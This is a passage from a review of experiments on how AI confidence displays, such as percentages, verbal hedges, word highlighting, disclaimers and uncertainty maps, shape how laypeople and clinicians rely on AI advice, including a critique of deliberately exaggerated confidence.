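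$$\text{gain}_{\text{matching}} = \tfrac12\,[f_H(1-h) - f_L h]$$

$$\text{gain}_{\text{reversed}} = \tfrac12\,[f_L(1-h) - f_H h]$$

The difference between the two is $\tfrac12(f_H - f_L)$, which depends only on how much more often people follow high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, not on their own skill. Any group that pays attention to the labels will therefore do better on the matching puzzles. On these simplified assumptions, a difference of 18 points means that people followed high-confidence advice 36 points more often.

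The study's index of automation bias confirms that the two comparisons overlap. The index is 0.46 for both "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice because both figures describe the same cases, in which the AI gave wrong advice with a high-confidence label. For the same reason, the index is 0.14 for both "calibrated" and low-confidence advice.

Every participant saw the same mix of matching and reversed labels, and nobody worked without labels, so the experiment can't show whether displaying confidence helped overall. The matching and reversed labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, and one set of puzzles may have been easier. The most solid result is that people responded strongly to the label. When they had the wrong answer and the AI had the right one at low confidence, they mostly kept their own.

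### Learning from feedback

People might do better if they could learn from experience how far to trust the displayed confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people, who each judged 50 times whether an AI was right and were told after each judgement whether it was. The supposed task was to say which colour was most common in a one-second animation of dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could base their judgements only on the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time.

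| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct confidence that was too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as those with the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct. In that group, 44% of people were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

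Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people convert the displayed confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is a person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. At the average starting values, $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, people treat a displayed 50% as about 65%, and a displayed 20% as about 41%. After each answer, the model adjusts both values in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Adjusting to an overconfident AI mostly requires a lower $b$, but adjusting to one whose confidence is reversed requires a negative $w$, so that people trust an answer less when the displayed confidence is higher. For many people, $w$ never became negative.

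This was an easy test of whether people can recalibrate an AI's confidence for themselves. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer would have been correct 97% of the time, and feedback was immediate. The people judging city photos had feedback on 10 photos at most, and the scores they saw may have been a poor guide to which answers were right. A dermatologist would also find it hard to learn this way, because biopsy results take days and a mole that looked harmless may never be biopsied.

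Feedback can also have harmful effects. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of a short run of confident errors. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. For each question, they said whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. In the comparison group, the AI was right 70% of the time and displayed 45–85% confidence when right and 20–55% when wrong. Another group had the same AI except on questions 11 to 15, where it was always wrong and displayed 70–100% confidence.

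Those five errors cut people's bets by about 1.4 cents. The group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, against 7 cents and 89% in the comparison group. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. A third group instead saw five right answers shown with 10–40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but their earnings still dropped to 4.2 cents a question.

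When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors, one error had no clear effect, and three lowered bets by 0.8 cents. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors correctly judged 90% of answers, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents, so their willingness to bet recovered more slowly than their judgement. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, and errors in trivia lowered bets on mathematics, though by less than on the subject where the errors occurred.

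Some of this caution was reasonable, since participants couldn't know that the run of errors was over. They were also betting on their own judgement of the AI's answer, so a low bet may have reflected self-doubt as much as distrust of the AI. The comparison AI was also unusually dependable. By design, every answer it gave at more than 55% confidence was right, so the confident errors broke a rule that had always held. People used to an AI that is sometimes wrong at high confidence might react less strongly to a few errors.

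### The case for exaggerating

Some experiments challenge the idea that displayed confidence should be calibrated. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) argues that an AI can be more helpful if it overstates its confidence.

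Their argument starts from the finding that people underuse advice. Participants answered questions with two options, such as whether a comment was sarcastic or which of two cities a photo showed, by placing a pointer on a scale between them. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI. It was roughly calibrated, and participants knew it was about 80% accurate, but they moved the pointer only about half the time. Depending on the task, their accuracy rose from 64–73% before the advice to 74–77% after it, which was lower than if they had copied the advice.

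Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train a model that predicts whether a person will react to a piece of advice and how far they will move. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. The change had the form

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

where $c$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer and $c'$ is the confidence people see. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 75% becomes 89%. The recommended answer stays the same, and so does the ranking of answers by confidence, so discrimination does not suffer. In simulations and then with new participants, the exaggerated advice led to more accurate final answers than the original advice.

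This seems to contradict the city-photo experiments, where a 10-point exaggeration did harm. The most likely explanation is that the advice here was 7 to 16 points better than the people receiving it, while the AI that judged city photos was only 5 points better. Exaggeration raises the confidence shown for wrong answers as well as right ones. According to the model of people's behaviour, they are most likely to react when advice is confident and wrong, because most of them start with the right answer and such advice contradicts it.

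The benefit may not last either. Participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they could not tell that the displayed confidence was too high. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results because the earlier work did not follow the effects of miscalibration over time. With regular feedback, people would probably learn to discount the inflated numbers, as they did in the dot experiment, or lose trust in the AI.

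Exaggerated confidence is also dangerous when someone compares the number with an action threshold. In the earlier example, a classifier labels a mole "nevus, 75%". The 25% probability of melanoma is above the 20.9% at which Young and colleagues flagged a lesion. With the example values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the screen would show "nevus, 89%". The doctor would infer an 11% probability of melanoma and might send the patient home.

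Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They present it as evidence that designers should consider how people respond to advice. Li and colleagues worry that the same technique could steer people into choices that harm them, especially where whoever sets the confidence has an interest in the outcome. Designers can also get more good advice used without misleading users by letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about, as in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

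### Fitting the AI's confidence to the user's own

Another objection is that displayed confidence should be accurate, but ordinary calibration is too weak a requirement. In 2023 Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that, even with a calibrated AI, a rational expert who gives more weight to higher confidence may be unable to make the best decisions if the expert knows things the AI doesn't. An invented example with 200 moles shows how this can happen.

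| AI's probability of melanoma | Doctor's own suspicion | Moles | Melanomas | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 40% | High | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 60% | Low | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 60% | High | 80 | 56 | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 moles it rates at 40% are melanomas, as are 60 of the 100 it rates at 60%. But when the doctor's suspicion is low, the moles rated at 60% are less likely to be melanomas than those rated at 40%. This could happen if the moles that look alarming in a photograph but don't worry the doctor are mostly of a harmless kind that the doctor can recognise by touch. If the threshold for a biopsy is a 25% risk, a doctor with low suspicion should biopsy a mole the AI rates at 40% but not one it rates at 60%. A doctor who becomes more worried as the AI's number rises will not follow that rule.

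Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, give the condition that rules this out. The AI's confidence $b$ and the person's own confidence $h$, both measured as the probability of the outcome $Y=1$ (here, melanoma), are perfectly aligned if

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

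In other words, the outcome never becomes less likely when the user's or the AI's confidence rises and the other does not fall. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition, 10 points in the example (30% minus 20%). The 2023 theory shows that this error limits how far decisions can fall short of the best possible. The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence. The doctor with low suspicion would then see 30% and 20% instead of 40% and 60%, and the one with high suspicion would see 50% and 70%.

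Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). With an AI's help, participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile of red and black cards. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw according to the AI's confidence, and people made better decisions when alignment was closer. But biasing the cards also changes how good people's own guesses are, which might explain part of the difference. The researchers reduced this problem by including two groups that saw the same distribution of cards and adjusting the AI's confidence for one of them to improve alignment.

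Alignment should also make an AI easier to learn to use. Suppose a doctor has four levels of suspicion and the AI has ten levels of confidence. Without alignment, the doctor might have to learn the right action for each of the 40 combinations separately. With perfect alignment, the doctor only has to learn how confident the AI must be before acting at each level of suspicion. That makes four thresholds, and they never rise as suspicion increases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the difficulty of learning by regret, the total value lost over $T$ decisions compared with always following the best rule. With $H$ levels of human confidence and $B$ levels of AI confidence, worst-case regret without alignment grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{HBT}$. Under perfect alignment, a suitable learning method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, however many levels of confidence the AI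 has.

They checked this on records from the card game and from the kind of tasks Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Alignment was imperfect throughout, but methods that assumed it still learned faster than one that didn't, except when predicting incomes from census data. The learners were computer programs that saw the outcome of every decision, so doctors may not learn as quickly.

To use the remedy, a clinic would have to ask doctors for their own probability before showing them the AI's, and it would need enough past cases to know how often the doctors' suspicions were right at each level. Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically not good at giving calibrated confidence. Doctors' self-confidence may also shift towards the AI's once they start using it, as participants' did in the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues. An adjustment fitted before doctors used the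 AI might therefore become inaccurate, so the clinic would have to keep checking it.

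## Experiments with chatbots that state or highlight their uncertainty

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave one short answer with a number or colour beside it, but a chatbot built on a large language model writes paragraphs. Someone who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy may get a "yes", three reasons, a maximum dose and two links, and the model may be right about everything except the dose. A single percentage can't show that the error is in the dose. According to *U-Lens* (2026), the reader of a long answer has to find the uncertain parts, judge them and decide what to do about them.

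A chatbot's prose also gives an impression of confidence, even without a number. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

### How sure an ordinary answer sounds

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its answers and explanations convey to readers. They showed 301 people a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The team calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but never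 showed it to participants.

Of the participants, 122 read the models' explanations unedited. The table shows how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC).

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only a little better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally thought the models more accurate than they were. The models' probabilities held a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but their prose conveyed very little of it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that developers tune models towards answers people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed ones. The second is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable next text supports it.

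The other 179 participants saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or similar words. Each answer had a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People gave higher estimates when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But the extra length didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the team varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" carried no information.

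To find out what informative wording would do, the team reanalyzed the data using only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on the original explanations. But people's own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, probably because people who doubted the model's answer often had no better one. Across the exam-question experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

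### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges may help people more if they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers the team had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge. The hedges were in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

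| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 | – |
| Correct | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence in the AI and willingness to use it, and they raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these four measures. The two wordings differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the AI, so the results don't show that first-person wording works better overall.

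Participants did interpret the two kinds of hedge differently. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who had seen first-person hedges cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who had seen impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often mentioned a hard question or conflicting sources.

Since the hedges were random, they told people nothing about which answers were wrong. Accuracy rose because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution paid off. An exploratory analysis makes it possible to estimate when this would stop being true. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and people respond in the same way, the net effect of a hedge is

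$$8.4\,(1-p) - 3.0\,p$$

This is positive only while $p$ is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, with a loss of 11.7 points and a gain of 15.2, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because each is based on a few hundred decisions. But a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would probably make its users less accurate by hedging at random.

By this measure, an impersonal hedge changed people's responses to hedged answers more than a first-person hedge did. The first-person group seems to have become warier in general. They rejected 44% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge.

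Neither wording undid the harm of wrong AI answers. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, people with no AI were right 65% of the time, while people who saw a first-person hedge with the AI's answer were right 52% of the time. One likely reason is that people used the AI instead of searching the internet. They drew on their own internet searches for 93% of answers given without the AI, compared with 19% of answers given with the unhedged AI.

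### What "likely" means

A phrase works as a confidence display only if readers attach roughly the right probability to it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?*, combined earlier psychological studies into a list of 115 phrases, with the average probability that people attach to each. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using phrases of this kind. They estimated how likely an answer was to be correct when the model used each phrase, by finding the set of values that best predicted which answers were correct.

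| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "sure" | 83% | 84% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

A reader who took "very likely" in the ordinary sense would be far too confident in those answers. But the fitted values depend on how often answers containing each phrase were right on one set of questions, so they shouldn't be taken as the model's definitions of the words. Some phrases probably came up only a few times. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses "likely". "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" also have exactly the same value, which suggests that there were too few data to tell them apart.

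Duan and colleagues also gave each of GPT-4o's confidence phrases the value people assign to it. On a set of school maths problems, this produced an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, because the surer wording tended to go with the wrong answers. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people found this reversed kind of confidence the hardest to unlearn. With values fitted to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.6.

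*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a tool that automatically converts hedges into confidence scores, using a dataset of phrases annotated by people. Such a tool could measure how sure an answer sounds, but not whether that confidence is justified.

Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, but people disagree about what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about designs that showed confidence. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

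### Marking the uncertain steps or words

Phrases and percentages usually cover the whole answer. A display could instead mark the parts that are in doubt, so that the reader of the drug answer would know to check the dose. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail of this kind helps. Their 192 participants, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone read the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could click the links in them or search the web. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information, and the other three groups, also of 48, each saw a different display:

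- **The whole answer.** The team asked the model for one percentage and drew its uncertainty as a red bar.
- **Each reasoning step.** The model split its answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. After a further calculation to adjust the percentages, people saw them in a diagram of linked boxes.
- **Each word.** The team used the probability the model had given each word as it wrote, and shaded improbable words in darker red. People could choose how uncertain a word had to be before it stood out.

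| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

The word-level display significantly increased agreement with the model. The increase was about 6 points both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so people's accuracy did not improve. (In another analysis in the paper, agreement with wrong answers rose by 11 points.) Villavicencio and colleagues think that word-level cues, such as a few words shown in red, reassure people about the rest of the text.

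Word probabilities are also an unreliable measure of whether a statement is true. A model might assign "doctor" and "physician" probabilities of about 50% each, although the sentence would be equally true with either word. It might also assign 99% probability to the name of the wrong drug. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

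The step-level display, by contrast, hardly changed agreement, but people checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that looking at the diagram felt like checking the answer. That would be worrying, because the model that made the mistake also supplied the arguments and the percentages.

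However, the step-level display may have mostly reduced searches that people didn't need, though it didn't make their final answers more accurate. People who saw it searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong, the same as the overall rate without a display, but on only 16% of those it got right.

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. The small differences in the table all favour having no display, but they could easily be due to chance. Even people who checked carefully often failed to find the mistake. One participant, who reported verifying answers by web search and being very confident in them, got half of them right.

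The study can't show whether the level of detail caused these effects, because each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual format. The word-level display might have raised agreement because it marked words, because word probabilities looked more reassuring than percentages the model had stated, or because people like heatmaps. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice, and that using one method for all three would have produced unrealistic displays. That seems fair, but it means the experiment compared three whole displays rather than three levels of detail. A study could isolate the level of detail by showing one group a set of step-level estimates and another group only the average of those same estimates.

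### Disclaimers and highlighting on logic questions

The simplest signal is a fixed reminder that the chatbot can be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a reminder with word highlighting in a judge-advisor experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The team randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad. One group saw the advice unaltered. A second also saw a sentence asking them to verify it. A third saw words marked in pink if the model had given them a probability between about 37% and 61%, and in red if the probability was lower. A fourth had to work out the recommended answer from the model's reasoning.

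On the logic questions, highlighting and hiding the answer both made people significantly more likely to resist wrong advice. Both groups also took less of the right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. On the jars, when the AI's figure would have improved their estimate, people adopted it outright 47% of the time with neither the disclaimer nor highlighting, 39% with the disclaimer and 30% with highlighting. The disclaimer and highlighting also made people less likely to adopt the figure when it would not have helped. People mostly became more sceptical of the AI, without getting much better at telling when to use it.

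The disclaimer did better on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice that people took by the share of wrong advice they took, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The increase may be due to chance, because it was the only significant result among the study's 12 comparisons of this ratio. If the effect is real, it presumably comes from people reading the arguments more carefully, since a disclaimer that is the same under every answer can't show which answers to doubt. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

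### Numbers, phrases, highlights and disclaimers compared

The table below compares the displays on the two most important outcomes. It gives the rate without the signal first, then the rate with it. For the hedges, "without" means unhedged answers that the same group saw. The rows for Bo and colleagues cover the logic questions.

| Signal | Study | Wrong advice resisted | Right advice followed |
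|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 48% → 45% | 83% → 77% |
| First-person hedge | Kim and colleagues | 44% → 52% | 92% → 89% |
| Impersonal hedge | Kim and colleagues | 33% → 48% | 95% → 83% |
| Highlighted words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 48% → 43% | 83% → 89% |
| Highlighted words | Bo and colleagues | 44% → 62% | 66% → 52% |
| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues | 44% → 56% | 66% → 71% |

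The rates are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differed and only Bo and colleagues asked for a first answer. Bo and colleagues' figures leave out people whose first answer already matched the AI's. Their resistance rate, unlike Schemmer and colleagues', also includes people whose first answer was wrong.

In four of the six rows, the signal improved one outcome and worsened the other, as happens when people become more or less trusting of all advice. The percentage did worse on both outcomes and the disclaimer did better on both, but neither study gives strong evidence of a real difference. Highlighting had opposite effects in the two studies. Bo's participants had already committed to their own answers, and they saw a reminder on every page of advice that red meant "uncertain". Villavicencio's participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, so they may have had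 less reason to resist it.

A much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues compared several formats. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medicine. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with matching wording, or no signal. The signals slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever signal they saw. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show which format would lead to better decisions.

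A warning's format may matter less than whether it appears on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one, usually out of the person's sight. When people read only the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones (an AUROC of 0.50). The team then rewrote the messages to describe each piece precisely and to hedge only when the move was wrong. With these messages, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

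The more precise descriptions account for some of that improvement. But when the team used the AI's own uncertainty to decide where to place the same hedges, people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The AI's uncertainty distinguished right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55). A chatbot in real use has to rely on such estimates because it doesn't have the researchers' list of wrong answers.

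## Experiments with doctors

A hospital can use several models to check an AI's advice before a doctor sees it, since it can't know in advance which answers are wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a randomised trial with 72 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI.

### A traffic light on flawed advice

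Each doctor assessed six patients from written case descriptions and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each one. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of the six. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

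Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because most displays tested on the public made people more or less trusting without improving their answers. But the trial can't show which cue made the difference. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it may have worked like a fixed disclaimer, making doctors more careful in general. Separating the effects would have required two more groups, each seeing only one of the cues.

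Under the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate the advice, and their average rating would set the traffic light's colour. The light therefore also did not show ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. The model that gave the advice was one of the three that rated it, but in the flawed cases it was rating text that contained an error inserted by the researchers. Those errors were probably easier to catch, because a model that can reach the right diagnosis has a good chance of noticing a planted mistake. It is less likely to notice its own mistake, and other models trained on similar text may make the same one. The traffic light might therefore work less well on the errors that ChatGPT makes in ordinary use.

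Under the registered colour rule, the light would be green only if all three models gave a rating of 100%, and red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. Red therefore meant that the models were less confident than usual, and advice could get a red light even though it was probably right. If the benchmark accuracy was 90%, for example, advice with an average rating of 85% would get a red light.

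Half of the advice contained an error, so extra caution helped more than it would in ordinary use, as with the random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If the 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases and came entirely from the three flawed ones, the gain on those three would be 15.2 points. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would then shrink to about 1.5 points. If the cues also made doctors doubt good advice and lose 2 points on the sound cases, the benefit would disappear. A hospital therefore needs separate results for flawed and sound advice to predict what the cues would do for its own doctors.

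### Probabilities on chest X-rays

An experiment with radiologists shows that an average can hide opposite effects. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probability for each possible condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

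The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their readings on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their readings got better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the AI's probabilities also improved the readings of radiologists who were unsure of their own judgment and worsened the readings of those who were confident. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve the radiologists' readings.

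More information shouldn't make a rational radiologist's assessments worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only reduce the benefit of the AI, but treating the two as independent can make assessments worse because the radiologist counts the same evidence twice.

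Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a certain condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also gives 40%. Since the AI has added no information, the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by six again and arrives at 80%. One who gives it half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of six and arrives at 62%. Underweighting the AI makes the error smaller here, but the radiologist would still have been more accurate without it.

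When the AI is nearly certain, double counting probably does little harm, because the AI is usually right and the radiologist moves in the right direction. A middling probability is more dangerous because it adds little information but can still move a radiologist away from a sound judgement.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output or to the AI alone, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees it. The fact-checking experiment led to a similar division of labour. Agarwal and colleagues also find that showing radiologists the AI's output would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists correctly combined it with their own judgement, so training might change the conclusion.

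The experiment compared AI probabilities with no AI. No radiologist saw the AI's verdict without a probability, so the experiment can't show whether the probabilities were better or worse than a plain "yes" or "no". Most of the other experiments with doctors also lack this comparison.

### Higher trust and faster reviews

One study of skin cancer diagnosis comes closer to isolating the effect of displayed confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians classified images of moles in three phases. They worked alone in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw the AI's calibrated confidence and an explanation that named and marked the suspicious features.

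The researchers could therefore compare images on which the AI was confident with images on which it was uncertain, both when clinicians could see how confident it was and when they couldn't. The table gives the clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnosis and their average trust in the AI's decision, which they rated from 1 to 10.

| | AI confident | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, AI's certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 |
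| Own confidence, AI's certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the AI, its certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the AI, its certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 |

When clinicians could see the AI's certainty, they were slightly more confident on cases where the AI was confident, by 0.13 points (p = 0.039). But some of that gap existed without the display, perhaps because the same images were hard for both the clinicians and the AI, and the display widened it by only 0.06 points. Clinicians' trust did not vary with the AI's certainty. They responded much less to the display than online participants did to confidence labels, possibly because the explanations took up the clinicians' attention. Because these ratings measure attitudes rather than decisions, clinicians may still have overridden uncertain advice more often than the ratings suggest.

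From the second phase to the third, clinicians' confidence rose by about 12% and their trust by about 18%, but their accuracy hardly changed (72.3% and 73.2%). They agreed with the AI slightly more often. On images where the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, though that rise could be due to chance. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice rather than from the explanations and confidence scores.

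Other researchers have counted higher trust as a success. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI that outlines infected areas on spinal MRI scans. They estimated its uncertainty by running the network many times with random parts switched off, then made a map that coloured each point on the scan by the uncertainty of the combined result. Nine physicians each reviewed 15 scans with only the outline and 15 with the map as well. With the map, their average trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds.

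Neither change is necessarily a benefit. The researchers chose a third of the scans because the AI had outlined them poorly, and a useful display should lower trust in those outlines. The published results break trust down by the physician's seniority but not by the quality of the outline. The physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher on average with the map (3.7) than without it (3.4), although the map did not change the outlines. Showing uncertainty may therefore have made the AI's work look better in general.

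Physicians may have finished their reviews sooner because the map helped them find the doubtful areas quickly, which would be a real gain, or because it led them to skip the rest. The map did contain useful information. The AI misclassified 2.1% of pixels on the third of scans with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% on the third with the highest. The map also marked the faulty region in four of the five scans on which the AI had obviously failed. But the study did not measure whether physicians caught more errors. In the chatbot experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people also checked less when they had a diagram of uncertain steps, and their answers were no more accurate.

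### Confidence alone or with an explanation

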